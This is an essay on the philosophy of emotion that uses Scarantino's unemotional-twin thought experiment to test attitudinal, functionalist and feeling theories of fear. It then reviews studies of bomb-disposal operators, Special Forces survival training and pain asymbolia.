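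Fear therefore does not need to represent its object as dangerous. Some other state, such as a perception, memory or belief, informs the father about his daughter, and his fear is a way of relating to what he has learned. The fear is correct if the situation is dangerous. Massin reports that Deonna and Teroni compare this to belief. A belief is correct only if it is true, but someone who believes that it is raining is thinking about the weather, not about truth.

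Scarantino's supposition that the twins feel the same fails if Deonna and Teroni are right. If fear is the feeling of one's body readied for avoidance, a twin whose body is not ready cannot have that feeling. He might perhaps have an illusion of readiness, as some people feel a limb they have lost. But a man who felt as if he were about to run away, and learned that he wasn't only by noticing that his legs were steady, would hardly resemble the composed soldier in the story.

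However, the theory may not exclude Twin Matt. He is about to run from a tiger, so his muscles are presumably tense and his weight is on his toes. A trained soldier would probably feel this, so he would feel his body's readiness to avoid the tiger without being afraid. Scarantino observes that Deonna and Teroni do not say what makes a readiness emotional, and presumes they think its goal, such as avoiding danger, is enough. If so, Twin Matt is a counterexample to their theory as well. They could reply that the readiness must also take control of the person, as Frijda required, and that the person must feel this happen. The twins would then feel different things, because they differ in what their bodies are ready to do and in how much else they can still attend to.

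### Objections to the attitudinal theory

Rossi and Tappolet (2020), in *What kind of evaluative states are emotions?*, argue that Deonna and Teroni have not shown that values are absent from the content of emotions. Even if a father's fear and anger are different attitudes, his fear may still represent the daycare as dangerous. Scarantino also doubts that the presence or absence of danger can make an emotion correct or incorrect unless the emotion represents danger. Deonna and Teroni say that fear is inappropriate when there is no danger, because it is inappropriate to feel ready to avoid something harmless. Scarantino replies that they needed to explain why that readiness is inappropriate, since a tendency to avoid things is just a disposition, and a disposition alone doesn't make any behaviour right or wrong.

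In 2022 Deonna and Teroni answered that the missing standard may come from the process that triggers the emotion. If the system that produces fear is sensitive to danger, then fear that arises without danger is inappropriate. Scarantino objects that something can be sensitive to danger without having the function of detecting it, just as the cracking submersible is sensitive to pressure without having an alarm for it. If Deonna and Teroni add that the system is supposed to detect danger, then it represents danger on the account of representation Scarantino accepts. They can still reject that account, or say that the system represents the danger but the fear does not. The disagreement is then partly about whether the system is part of the emotion, as Scarantino believes, or only causes it.

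He also objects that a theory on which emotions motivate must say what they motivate people to bring about. We can imagine a counterpart of fear that detects danger in order to make an animal run towards it. Both states would detect danger, so fear must differ by also representing the danger as something to avoid. Deonna and Teroni recognise no such content, and Scarantino asks why fear and anger about the same fact should then lead to different behaviour. Their comparison of emotions with desire suggests a natural answer. Someone who desires that his daughter be at daycare is moved to bring this about by the desire itself, without representing anything further. Fear and anger could likewise lead to different behaviour because they are different attitudes, one a readiness to avoid and the other a readiness to retaliate.

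The objection to making feeling essential is harder to answer. Scarantino points out that admiration for a sunset or regret about a hand of poker may involve no noticeable feeling in the body. He also thinks a definition should not rule out unconscious emotions in advance, because researchers have proposed them to explain how people are affected by images they don't consciously see. Deonna and Teroni distinguish having a feeling from being able to report it. A man may feel afraid of failing in life even if he can't say at the moment that he is afraid. Their distinction allows for many emotions that people fail to notice but, unlike Scarantino's theory, not for fear in a sea slug that feels nothing.

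### Feelings as guides to flexible action

If fear could have its effects without being felt, why do animals feel it? Kron and Weksler (2022), in *The Feelings of Goals Hypothesis*, propose that emotional feelings evolved because they make movement flexible. In a reflex, a stimulus produces one fixed movement, as when a dog touched between the toes pulls back its leg. An oryx fleeing a lioness moves differently in every chase. A fixed plan of muscle contractions could not guide it, so Kron and Weksler infer that the oryx must represent a goal that many movements could achieve.

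A human could represent the goal of keeping away from the lioness by thinking "I must keep a safe distance". The oryx probably lacks the concepts for this, and Kron and Weksler suggest that the feeling of fear takes the place of this thought. The feeling represents the goal without using concepts or specifying movements, and it includes the motivation to reach that goal.

They claim that feelings make flexible action possible for animals that cannot represent goals with concepts, not that stronger feelings make people more flexible. Twin Matt feels no fear and acts more flexibly than his frightened counterpart, but he is not a counterexample because he can think about exits, children and documentaries. They call behaviour flexible if the stimulus does not determine the movement, and by this standard Regular Matt, who runs and then climbs, is flexible too.

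The proposal suggests that an unemotional twin is easier to imagine among humans than among other animals. An oryx without fear might be unable to represent its goal, and so unable to dodge and turn as a frightened oryx does. Kron and Weksler allow that some "cold" state might represent goals outside emotional situations, so they do not prove that an unemotional oryx is impossible.

If the hypothesis is right, anyone who has the feeling of fear also has the goal of keeping away and some motivation to reach it. This rules out a lion tamer who has the feeling but no motive at all to avoid the lion, though it does not clearly rule out Twin Matt, who has that goal and acts on it. Two people may feel the same goal but give it different priority, unless its priority is also part of what they feel. The hypothesis therefore explains the goal of fear better than it explains why that goal takes priority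 over others.

The guiding state also may not have to be a feeling. The argument shows that the oryx needs to represent a goal without concepts, but an unconscious representation might do this equally well. Scarantino thinks that fear could perform its main function without being felt, but suggests that pleasant and unpleasant feelings may still reinforce behaviour and that experience may combine information from different sources.

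### Whether a feeling can be separated from its effects

Scarantino's extension of the twin argument works only if we can identify the feeling of fear without mentioning what it makes people ready to do. We can do this for some of the feelings involved, such as a pounding heart, which feels much the same whether we are climbing stairs or facing a tiger. We can easily imagine both Matts having these feelings, but few people would identify them with fear.

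Regular Matt's dread, by contrast, is hard to describe without saying that he feels he has to get away and cannot take his mind off the tiger. If we leave that out, we are left with an unpleasant, tense feeling that could equally belong to embarrassment or a stomach upset. The way he attends to the tiger also changes his experience, since the tiger fills his awareness while Twin Matt is also aware of the exit and the child. Their experience as a whole must therefore differ, and anyone who says that they share the feeling of danger has to treat that feeling as a part that stays the same when everything around it changes.

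A defender of Scarantino can answer that describing a feeling by its usual effects does not make those effects essential to it. People describe pains as stabbing or burning without thinking that every such pain involves a knife or a fire. David Lewis imagined a man whose pain has none of the usual effects, and many people find such a man conceivable. Similarly, dread might usually, but not always, produce an urge to escape.

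Proust, in *The Representational Structure of Feelings*, defends a position between these two. She argues that people's beliefs can override their feelings in controlling what they do, but cannot entirely suppress the feelings or their potential to motivate. On this view, a man who felt real dread could act as calmly as Twin Matt, but like the frightened firefighter, he would still feel some pull towards running. Scarantino's soldier has no such pull to resist, so if Proust is right, he does not have the feeling, even if we stipulate that he does.

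This seems the most plausible view of ordinary fear, and it makes the extended argument weaker than the original one. We can imagine fairly clearly a man who believes that a tiger is dangerous, wants to escape and is not afraid, but it is harder to imagine one who feels about the tiger exactly as a terrified person does and has no inclination to run. But a theorist who rules out the second man for this reason has accepted that an inclination to act is part of the feeling, or at least inseparable from it, so she can no longer treat the feeling as something that merely happens to come before the action.

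She can still disagree with Scarantino about whether fear has to be felt. His extended twin example cannot settle this, because it keeps the feeling and removes the urgency. The relevant case is an agent who feels nothing but whose urge to escape interrupts everything else.

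## Whether the same functional organisation guarantees the same emotions

Twin Matt and Regular Matt share beliefs and desires but differ in functional organisation, so a functionalist can expect them to differ in emotion. A harder test for functionalism is an agent whose inner states do everything Regular Matt's do. If he could still lack fear, fear depends on something besides functional organisation, such as the material of the brain, the history of the species, or a feeling that it does not guarantee. Philosophers devised most of the relevant cases for pain, desire or thought rather than fear.

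| Case | What it holds fixed | What it varies | What it is meant to refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemotional twin | Beliefs, desires and intentions | Urgency, attention and bodily change | That those states make an action emotional |
| Super-spartans | Pain | All outward signs of pain | That pain is a disposition to behave |
| Weather Watchers | Thoughts, feelings and desires | The capacity to behave | That wanting something requires a disposition to act |
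| A population acting as one mind | Functional organisation | What carries it out | That functional organisation is enough for a mind |
| Zombies | The whole physical make-up | Conscious experience | That physical facts logically entail experience |
| Gradual replacement | Functional organisation | The material, one neuron at a time | That experience depends on the material |
| Lewis's madman | The inner state that is pain in most people | Its causes and effects | That pain must play its usual role in everyone who has it |
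| Swampman | Present physical make-up | The past | That present make-up settles what someone thinks |
| Reverse twin | Urgent tendencies that ready the body | Feelings | That emotions have to be felt |

### Super-spartans

Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, attacked the theory behind the proposal that agents who would behave alike in every situation have the same emotions. He compared pain to a disease. When doctors discovered the virus that causes polio, they concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio, because "polio" had always meant the disease normally responsible for the symptoms, not the symptoms themselves. He thought that pain is likewise a cause of wincing and groaning, and a cause can occur without its usual effects.

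Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans" who think it important never to show pain. After years of training, the adults don't wince, scream or sweat, and they mention their agony, if at all, in a pleasant voice. A behaviourist might point out that their children still cry, so Putnam supposed that after millions of years the children are born with the adults' convictions. To remove even spoken reports, he added "super-super-spartans", who pretend not to know what pain is. One of them may be thinking that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family. He is in pain, but this implies nothing about how he behaves, or even how he normally behaves.

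A behaviourist could object that nobody could ever find out about such pain. Putnam replied that it could be investigated in ways other than watching behaviour. Suppose scientists learned to decode human brain waves into unspoken thoughts, and the same code turned the super-super-spartans' waves into coherent complaints in English. Chance would not produce coherent English, so this would be good evidence of pain, though later discoveries could overturn it.

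A better objection is that Putnam attacked too crude a version of behaviourism. According to *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms*, behaviourists typically claimed only that being in one mental state rather than another makes a discoverable difference to how someone is disposed to behave. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, and a super-super-spartan may still be disposed to scream if he stops caring about his family's honour. But anyone who defends behaviourism this way has to mention what the spartan cares about, which moves the view towards functionalism. Putnam sketched a functionalist view in a note to his own paper.

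A super-spartan about fear might walk to the exit as calmly as Twin Matt while feeling terrified, so a calm walk alone doesn't show that Twin Matt is unafraid. But fear may be harder to hide than pain, because it affects memory and perception as well as the face. The frightened super-spartan would have to keep his hands steady, remember the exit, recognise the shadow as a shadow and notice the child. If he did all this without effort, Scarantino would see no reason to call him afraid. If it took a great effort of will, his inner organisation would differ from Twin Matt's. So the case counts against behavioural sameness as a test of emotion, but not against functional sameness.

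### Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson went further in *Mental Reality* (1994) and imagined creatures that cannot behave at all. His Weather Watchers are intelligent beings rooted to the ground. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions and desires, and a deep interest in the local weather, but they are not even disposed to do anything. In the version retold in *thought experiments on desire* (2018), they want sunshine and light rain and are averse to dark clouds. Strawson was arguing against what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the action-based theory of desire. On that theory, Nora's desire for tea is her disposition to get some, and her pleasant thoughts about tea are only associated effects.

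An action-based theorist may reply that a Weather Watcher would seek the sun if it had legs. Strawson answered that the conditions for triggering a disposition cannot include turning something into an agent. In *Whimsical Desires*, Milligan (2007) gives the example of a heap of chemicals, which is not disposed to applaud at the opera merely because it would applaud if someone organised it into a person. Milligan adds that the conditions cannot include a change in what someone considers desirable. Otherwise Gandhi would have been disposed to commit murder, since he would have tried to kill people if he had thought it good.

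This restriction depends on distinguishing a disposition to do something from a disposition to become disposed to do it. Milligan cites Smith (1998), in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers*, as a commentator who regards the distinction as a quibble in this context. The distinction matters for the two Matts because Twin Matt is not disposed to panic now, even though he might well panic if he lost his training.

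Milligan also offers a more ordinary case of desire without any disposition to act. A man's friend theorises that a strange substance on a distant planet is water. The man wants his friend to be right, so he wants the substance to be water, but he can do nothing about it. The example is plausible partly because he has so little at stake in the planet itself. Milligan accepts that deep but helpless desires, such as a bereaved person's longing for someone who has died, do come with tendencies to act, even though the actions cannot bring the person back. His argument therefore gives little support to the idea that strong emotions can occur without any such tendency.

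A Weather Watcher might be able to dread a hailstorm on Frijda's view, since he allowed that emotional tendencies can lead to purely mental actions. The Watcher's thoughts might return to the approaching cloud until it could think of nothing else. Scarantino's definition creates a further difficulty. It holds that the fear system exists because it got animals to safety. A system that had never moved anything could not have been selected for that effect, so Scarantino would have to say either that the Watcher's dread is not fear or that its ancestors once fled from danger.

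### Block's population

Super-spartans and Weather Watchers have inner lives without the matching behaviour. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Ned Block instead tried to describe a system with a person's functional organisation but no mind. He assumed for the sake of argument that a table of instructions could describe a person's organisation, as it can describe a drinks machine's. Each instruction specifies what the system should do and which state it should enter next, given its present state and input.

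Block then imagined that the billion people of China followed such a table for an hour. Each person has a radio and one simple instruction to carry out. Satellites display the system's current state, and the radios connect the people to an artificial body with sensors and limbs. If the table described Regular Matt and the body met a tiger, the body would run in a random direction, climb a tree and say that it was terrified. Yet it is hard to believe that anything would be terrified, as the people would only be pressing buttons. Block thought it was at least seriously doubtful that the whole system would have any mental states, especially feelings.

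Functionalists could try to exclude the population of China by definition. Putnam had already proposed that nothing capable of pain could have parts that were themselves organised to feel pain. Block objected by imagining tiny aliens who build spaceships that behave exactly like elementary particles. A human visitor eats the local food, and over the years these ships replace the matter in her body. She would hardly stop having experiences just because there were aliens inside her smallest parts. Putnam's proposal therefore seems to give the wrong result, and the only reason to adopt it is to avoid the China example.

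A more promising response is to distrust our reaction. Someone who looked at a brain one cell at a time would see only cells exchanging chemicals, and would find no terror there either. We know that brains have experiences because we have them ourselves, not because it is obvious from the parts. This response weakens Block's example but doesn't give a reason to think that the population feels anything.

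### Zombies and two kinds of guarantee

A zombie differs from a person only in lacking experience. Maden (2020), in *Why ‘Zombies’ Cause Problems for Brain Science and Consciousness*, asks readers to imagine an atom-for-atom replica of themselves that winces when someone punches it but feels no pain. David Chalmers made such cases famous in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). According to an article from the Royal Institute of Philosophy, Chalmers's own zombie would have written the same book about consciousness.

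Chalmers argues that the description of a zombie contains no contradiction, so the physical facts do not logically entail the facts about experience. The functional facts do not entail them either, since a zombie has the same functional organisation as its conscious twin. A zombie Regular Matt would feel no dread, but he would still sweat, forget the exit, climb the tree and tell people afterwards how awful it was.

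According to Maden, Daniel Dennett replies that zombies are not really conceivable and that a gap in our explanations need not be a gap in the world. Another objection, in the Royal Institute of Philosophy article, is that a zombie's pretence would have to be total, which would make it a way of life rather than a pretence. This seems to misdescribe the case, because a zombie is not trying to deceive anyone. It says that it is afraid because its brain is in the same state as a frightened person's.

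Chalmers thinks zombies are logically possible, just as a world with different laws of gravity is. But he doesn't think they could exist in our world, because our laws of nature connect functional organisation with experience. In his view, then, functional organisation guarantees a felt emotion as a matter of natural law, though not of logic.

### Replacing a frightened man's neurons

Chalmers defended the natural guarantee in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). His main example is a man watching a basketball game among brightly dressed fans, but the argument applies equally to Regular Matt facing the tiger.

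1. Suppose that a silicon system could have exactly Regular Matt's functional organisation, down to the level of single neurons, and feel nothing.
2. Replace one of his neurons with a chip that responds to every signal just as the neuron did. His organisation and behaviour do not change. Continue until his whole brain is silicon.
3. He feels dread at the start and, on the supposition, nothing at the end. His dread must therefore either disappear at a single replacement or fade.
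4. It would be very strange if one neuron among billions made the difference between full dread and none.
5. If the dread fades, then at some point he feels only slight unease. Since his organisation is the same as ever, he still sincerely says that he has never been so frightened, and his thinking has no defect that could explain the mistake.
6. It is hard to believe that a rational and attentive man could be so wrong about what he is feeling. It is more plausible that his dread never fades, and that the silicon system feels it too.

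This only shows that the silicon system feels something. To argue that it feels the same, Chalmers takes two stages of the replacement that are close together but supposedly differ in experience. He imagines installing the later stage's chips as a spare circuit beside the neurons they would replace, with a switch between the two. Each time someone flips the switch, the man's experience should change, say from red to blue or back. But he would notice nothing, because both circuits affect the rest of his brain in the same way. In the circus case, Regular Matt's feeling might alternate between dread and mild excitement while he insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds this even harder to accept than fading.

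John Searle had described a different outcome in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). A patient whose brain surgeons are replacing with silicon might go blind while he hears his own voice say that he can see. Similarly, Regular Matt might become calm inside and listen helplessly to his own screams. Chalmers replies that this would involve new thoughts, such as "I am not afraid, so why am I screaming?", and that nothing in the brain has changed in a way that could account for them. Searle could say that thoughts can change without a change in functional organisation, but the new thoughts would then be remarkably disconnected from everything else in the man's head.

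Other critics point out that people do make large mistakes about their own experience. Some patients with brain damage deny that they are blind, and healthy people can miss major changes in a picture. Chalmers can answer that the patients' brains do not function normally, and that people usually miss changes they are not attending to. A man asked to concentrate on his dread while it comes and goes seems different. Still, the argument appeals to what is plausible and does not derive a contradiction, so someone confident that silicon cannot feel may prefer to accept that such mistakes would happen.

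A practical objection is that a chip might have to be very like a neuron to replace one. Neurons respond to hormones and to chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue, and they alter their own connections over time. The problem is especially serious for fear, because adrenaline and signals from the heart and gut affect what a frightened person's brain does next. If only neurons can do all this, Chalmers's conclusion may be true but apply to few things other than brains.

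The argument applies to Block's population only if the people match Regular Matt in the required detail. If each person did the work of one neuron, the same reasoning would apply, since small agents could replace neurons just as chips could. But if the people followed a table that matched him only in broad outline, no series of neuron-by-neuron replacements would connect him to them.

### Lewis's madman and the calm soldier

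David Lewis was a functionalist, but he denied that a state must play its usual role in every person who has it. In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), he described a madman whose pain is caused by moderate exercise on an empty stomach. The pain makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he doesn't want to get rid of it. Lewis also described a Martian whose pain has the usual causes and effects but consists in the inflation of small cavities in his feet. Lewis wanted a theory that allowed both to be in pain.

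Lewis's solution was that someone is in pain if he is in the state that usually plays the role of pain in the appropriate population. If the firing of certain neurons plays that role in humans, the madman is in pain when those neurons fire, whatever they make him do. The Martian is in pain when his cavities are inflated, because that state plays the role in Martians. Lewis listed several considerations that help determine the appropriate population. It should perhaps be ours, because the concept of pain is ours. It should also be one to which the individual belongs, preferably one in which he is not exceptional, and it should be a natural group such as a species.

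On this theory, an individual's own functional organisation does not guarantee which emotions he has. A man could be wired so unusually that the state that is hunger in other people makes him flee from tigers, sweat and forget exits. His organisation is the same as Regular Matt's, but on Lewis's account he is hungry and not afraid. Many functionalists would prefer to say he is afraid, because that state plays the role of fear in him.

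Lewis's theory also offers a way to say that Twin Matt is afraid although his fear does not move him. For this to be right, several things would have to be true of him:

- Some inner state plays the role of fear in most human beings.
- Twin Matt is in that state when he sees the tiger. His training must therefore have blocked the state's effects and not prevented the state itself.
- The state can occur without those effects. If it is activity in one small region of the brain, this may be possible. If it includes the narrowing of attention and the preparation of the body, Twin Matt cannot be in it.
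- The appropriate population is humanity and not soldiers with his training. This seems a fair assumption, because a military unit is not a natural group in the way that a species is.

If all this were true, the premise that Twin Matt's flight is unemotional would be in doubt. He would resemble patients with pain asymbolia, who say they feel pain but are not troubled by it. Scarantino can stipulate that training stopped the fear from arising, but we cannot tell from Twin Matt's steady hands and good memory alone which kind of training he had.

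A belief-desire theorist might apply Lewis's theory more directly, proposing that the belief that one is in danger and the desire to avoid danger together make up the state that usually plays fear's role in human beings. Twin Matt has both, so he would be afraid, just as the madman is in pain. But this belief and desire do not usually play that role. Most people who cross a busy road believe that the traffic is dangerous and want to avoid it, yet they cross calmly and cautiously, without trembling or forgetting where they are going.

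### Swampman at the circus

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, appears to recognise Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson denied that it recognises them, since it has never met them. He also denied that its words mean anything or that it has thoughts, because it never learned its words.

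Now suppose the lightning makes a replica of Regular Matt in front of the escaped tiger. Swamp Matt trembles, takes a shadow for a second tiger and climbs the tree. His tendency to get away has control precedence to the highest degree. But Scarantino requires an emotion to have a function, and he defines a thing's function as a past effect that explains why the thing exists now. Swamp Matt's avoidance system has no past effects and exists because of the lightning, so it has no function, and he is not afraid. By the same reasoning, he has no emotions at all, and nothing in him represents the tiger as dangerous. Scarantino does not draw this conclusion in his 2014 chapter, but it follows from his definition.

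Scarantino could accept that Swamp Matt's state is not an emotion. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan, who also explain representation by past selection, have generally accepted that Swampman lacks beliefs. They take their theories to describe what beliefs and functions are in the actual world, and they think intuitions about freak replicas are weak evidence against those theories. Similarly, a chemist can identify water by its composition even though we can imagine a liquid that looks and tastes the same but is made of something else. Scarantino could say that biologists group emotions by what they evolved to do, and that Swamp Matt's state does not belong in that grouping.

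The comparison with water is less convincing if Swamp Matt feels dread. His brain is exactly like Regular Matt's, so on Chalmers's principle he has the same experiences. Someone who watched him scream in the tree and denied that he was afraid, on the grounds that his ancestors were never in danger, would be talking about something other than fear.

Another reply is to let Swamp Matt acquire functions. Scarantino defines functions relative to a process of selection and mentions natural and cultural selection only as examples, so learning might count too. If running away keeps Swamp Matt safe on several occasions and his brain strengthens the tendency as a result, its past successes partly explain why he still has it. After a few narrow escapes, he could then feel fear. But he would still not have been afraid of the first tiger, even if that episode was just like his later ones.

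Scarantino could also adopt a different account of functions, such as the one John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed in 1987, on which a thing's function depends on how it tends to promote survival, not on what it did in the past. Swamp Matt's avoidance system has such a tendency, so it has a function from the moment he appears. This would make him afraid. But Scarantino would have to reconsider some of his other arguments, such as his contrast between a submersible with a pressure alarm and one that just happens to crack loudly at the same depth. If the noise would save the crew, it too might have a function.

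The least damaging change to Scarantino's definition may be to separate what makes a state an emotion from what gives it a standard of correctness. Frijda identified emotions with urgent tendencies and said nothing about their evolutionary past. Scarantino could likewise count Swamp Matt's urgent tendency as an emotion, and use past selection only to explain why ordinary fear is mistaken when there is no danger. Swamp Matt would then have an emotion very like fear, though it could not be correct or incorrect. The definition would no longer exclude the man with a sudden compulsion to get away from striped objects, but this is a minor drawback for those who already think he is afraid.

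### An urge to escape without a feeling

When the reverse twin sees the tiger, he has the overwhelming tendency to get away that Twin Matt lacks. It interrupts what he was doing, distorts his memory and makes him tremble, but he feels no fear. Scarantino counts this as an emotion because his definition does not mention feelings. He even allows that some guilt and shame may consist only of mental actions, with no accompanying experience. William James would deny that the reverse twin is afraid, and so would Deonna and Teroni, since on their attitudinal theory fear is a felt readiness of the body.

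The story has two versions. In the first, the reverse twin can tell that something is missing. He may notice that his legs are carrying him up a tree and say, with some surprise, that he feels nothing. Since Regular Matt would not say this, the two differ in functional organisation. In the second, the reverse twin insists that he is terrified, just as Regular Matt does, but he is wrong, which makes him like a zombie with respect to fear. Chalmers's replacement argument applies only to the second version. If it succeeds, our laws of nature rule out such a twin.

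*Galen got there first* (2005) quotes Galen Strawson's description of somewhat similar creatures, the Aldebaranians. They have sensations and beliefs but no capacity for pleasure, displeasure or any other affect. They also have what Strawson called M states, which combine with their beliefs to make them move as if they were pursuing goals. He recognised that some people would call M states desires, but he thought desire requires a connection with affect. If he is right, a creature without affect cannot want to escape, let alone be afraid.

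Strawson's description leaves out urgency, so an Aldebaranian might be more like Twin Matt than like the reverse twin. Adding urgency makes it more natural to speak of an emotion. If an Aldebaranian dropped its food, forgot the way home and shook whenever a predator appeared, zoologists would probably say that it was afraid before they had decided whether it felt anything. A feeling theorist can reply that these signs usually accompany dread in humans, and that the zoologists could be relying on them in a creature where they don't reliably indicate fear.

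Ralph Adolphs and Daniel Andler defended an approach close to Scarantino's in *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings* (2018). They treat emotions as central states causally connected to behaviour and other cognitive states, and they set conscious experience aside at the start. In their view, scientists can then study emotions in animals without first deciding what the animals feel, and can look for the brain mechanisms behind particular features of emotion. They do not deny that people have emotional feelings, but they treat how feelings relate to emotions as a further question, so they can accept that the reverse twin has an emotion.

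Scarantino responded in the same issue of *Emotion Review* with *Two Challenges for Adolphs and Andler's Functionalist Theory of Emotions* (2018). His theory, like theirs, does not define emotions by feelings, but it does define them partly by what they were selected to do. A theory that relied only on present causal connections would avoid the awkward result that Swamp Matt has no emotions, since his states are connected just as Regular Matt's are. Like Scarantino's theory, it would still have to distinguish emotions from hunger.

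Setting experience aside is a sensible way to begin research, since a scientist can measure a rat's freezing more easily than its dread, but it does not show that the feeling is inessential. Doctors could study polio by its symptoms before they knew about the virus, and they later found that some patients with the symptoms did not have the disease. A feeling theorist can hold that research on urgent tendencies is at the same stage. Scarantino can use the same comparison to argue that the urgent tendency is the underlying cause and the feeling is one of its symptoms.

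## People who resemble the twin: soldiers, patients and experiments

A philosopher can give invented people such as Twin Matt, the reverse twin and Swamp Matt any combination of states, but real people have only the combinations that human nervous systems produce. If the beliefs, feelings, bodily changes and urges of fear always occurred together in real people, we would have some reason to suspect that the twin could not really exist. Studies of soldiers, patients and volunteers suggest that some of these parts can occur without others, although not always in the combinations that Scarantino's argument requires.

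### Bomb-disposal operators

Someone who does dangerous work calmly may be unafraid, less afraid than other people, or afraid but able to control it. *Development of Courage in Military Personnel in Training and Performance in Combat* (Rachman, 1982) helps to separate these possibilities by distinguishing courage from fearlessness. Following the psychologist Peter Lang, Rachman treated fear as a loose combination of what people do, what they say they feel and how their bodies react. A person who keeps going despite felt fear and its bodily signs is courageous, and one who keeps going without them is fearless. Practice can turn courage into fearlessness. A novice parachutist jumps although she is frightened, while a veteran no longer feels any fear. By these definitions, the firefighter who walks to the exit longing to run is courageous, and Twin Matt is fearless.

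Rachman and his colleagues studied British Army bomb-disposal operators who served four-month tours in Northern Ireland. Seventeen operators died doing this work between 1969 and 1981, and about one in four received a decoration for gallantry. In a laboratory experiment published by Cox, Hallam, O'Connor and Rachman in 1983, operators had to make difficult discriminations under threat of an electric shock. During the two hardest of the four stages, decorated men had lower heart rates than equally experienced men without decorations. Yet both groups described their feelings in the same way, reporting little apprehension and no anxiety.

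*Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* reports groups of only seven decorated men, seven undecorated men and seven civilians, so a few unusual individuals could account for the difference. It also says the decorated men were more accurate, whereas Rachman reports that they did only as well as their undecorated colleagues. Neither group of operators was anxious, so the experiment can't show what fear adds to an action, but it does suggest that a man's pulse doesn't reliably indicate what he would say he feels.

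A later study supports this. In *Second Year Report*, Rachman (1990) tested 28 operators in the laboratory before their tours. The correlations between heart rate and reported anxiety were mostly between 0.20 and 0.25, so differences in one accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Two men who later received decorations had low heart rates in the test and total anxiety scores of 58 and 59, against a group average of 147.5. Another man, who had a high heart rate but mild anxiety, also had an excellent tour. Rachman presented these comparisons as preliminary because some of the men had not yet completed their tours.

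Real bombs frightened people more than the laboratory did. In Rachman's fullest sample, nearly two-thirds of operators reported significant fear at some stage of their tour, more often in the first three weeks than later. Sweating and trembling were common during operations, but virtually everyone performed well. Most operators were therefore courageous at least once, and the one in three or so who never reported significant fear seem to have been fearless throughout. By the end of the tour, some operators had forgotten fear they had reported earlier, so relying on their memories would have understated their fear.

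The fearless minority makes the soldier in Scarantino's story easier to believe in. These men knew that a mistake could kill them and presumably wanted to live, yet they worked without noticeable fear. It is less clear that they shared their frightened colleagues' beliefs. Rachman thinks that good training lowers people's estimates of danger and raises their confidence. New operators became almost as confident as veterans after dealing with their first genuine device, while hoaxes and false alarms did not affect their confidence. A belief-desire theorist can cite these men to support the view that Twin Matt is calm because he expects to cope.

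Rachman also followed 21 soldiers through parachute training, and the results favour this theorist over one who mentions only danger. Trainees who were more confident before the course felt less fear during their most dangerous jump, but their fear was unrelated to how dangerous they thought jumping was. So whether people believe they can handle something predicts their fear better than whether they believe it is dangerous, which is the belief Scarantino gives both Matts.

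The more frightened trainees also reported more bodily reactions, but rated their jumps no worse. This doesn't refute the claim that fear narrows attention and distorts memory, because a parachutist at the aircraft door has little left to work out, whereas Regular Matt has to remember a building.

### Special Forces soldiers in survival training

Twin Matt belongs to an elite unit. The psychiatrist Charles Morgan studied comparable soldiers at the US Army's survival school, where they get little food or sleep and go through a mock captivity with interrogations. In *Plasma neuropeptide-Y concentrations in humans exposed to military survival training*, Morgan, Wang and colleagues (2000) measured neuropeptide Y, which reduces anxiety when researchers inject it into an animal's amygdala. They took blood from 21 soldiers before training and immediately after an interrogation, and from another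 49 before training and a day after it ended. Neuropeptide Y levels rose after interrogation and were higher in Special Forces soldiers than in others. A day after training, levels were back to where they started in the Special Forces soldiers but below that in the rest.

Elite soldiers' calm does not seem to come from a lack of bodily response. In a 2001 study of 44 soldiers, summarised in *A systematic review of resilient performance in defence and security settings*, Morgan had instructors score how soldiers behaved under interrogation as a measure of their mental clarity. Higher scores went with larger responses of neuropeptide Y (a correlation of 0.58) and of the stress hormone cortisol (0.45). More recently, *Catecholaminergic Adaptation to Extreme Military Stress* found that special forces soldiers had more norepinephrine, a chemical that helps prepare the body for action, in their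 blood during survival training than after 28 days of recovery.

Such a course is extremely stressful. *The catecholamine neurotransmitter precursor tyrosine increases anger during exposure to severe psychological stress* reports that heart rates during one mock interrogation reached an average peak of 173.5 beats a minute, although the participants were not exercising hard. A man whose palms stayed dry and hands stayed steady through that, as Twin Matt's do, would be very unusual.

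Strong bodily reactions don't show that these soldiers were afraid, since hunger, exhaustion and effort also change hormone levels. But they are evidence against assuming that a highly trained man's body must react only weakly if he acts well. They also suggest a possibility between lacking fear and controlling it by willpower, in which neuropeptide Y may damp a stress reaction already under way without any effort from the person.

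It is also uncertain whether training produces the difference. Morgan, Hazlett and Dial-Ward (2008) asked 774 soldiers who were trying to enter the Special Forces about symptoms of dissociation, such as feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings. Those who had any symptoms in ordinary circumstances were significantly less likely to be selected. The army may therefore be choosing people who already react unusually well to stress. Scarantino could change the story to match, because his argument doesn't depend on how Twin Matt became fearless, though this would matter to an opponent who suspects that the two men were different all along.

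People with front-line experience describe reactions that fit neither Matt. In the interviews behind *Moving targets*, they recalled apprehension and widely spread attention while a threat was only possible, then intense arousal, sharply focused attention and action once it became real. Several felt overwhelmed afterwards, when they began to think about what had happened. Their attention narrowed as Regular Matt's did, but apparently onto the things that mattered. If so, trained people may have an urgent tendency to act that serves them well, and they differ from Regular Matt in which action has become urgent.

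### Pain asymbolia

Scarantino extends his argument by supposing that the twins share a feeling as well as their beliefs and desires. The nearest thing to a real example is a condition called asymbolia for pain. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel gave it that name in 1928, when they described a woman with brain damage who hardly reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases since, usually in people with damage in or near the insula, a region folded into the side of the brain. According to *Pain asymbolia*, Schilder had recorded eleven of them by 1930, which suggests that doctors may be overlooking others.

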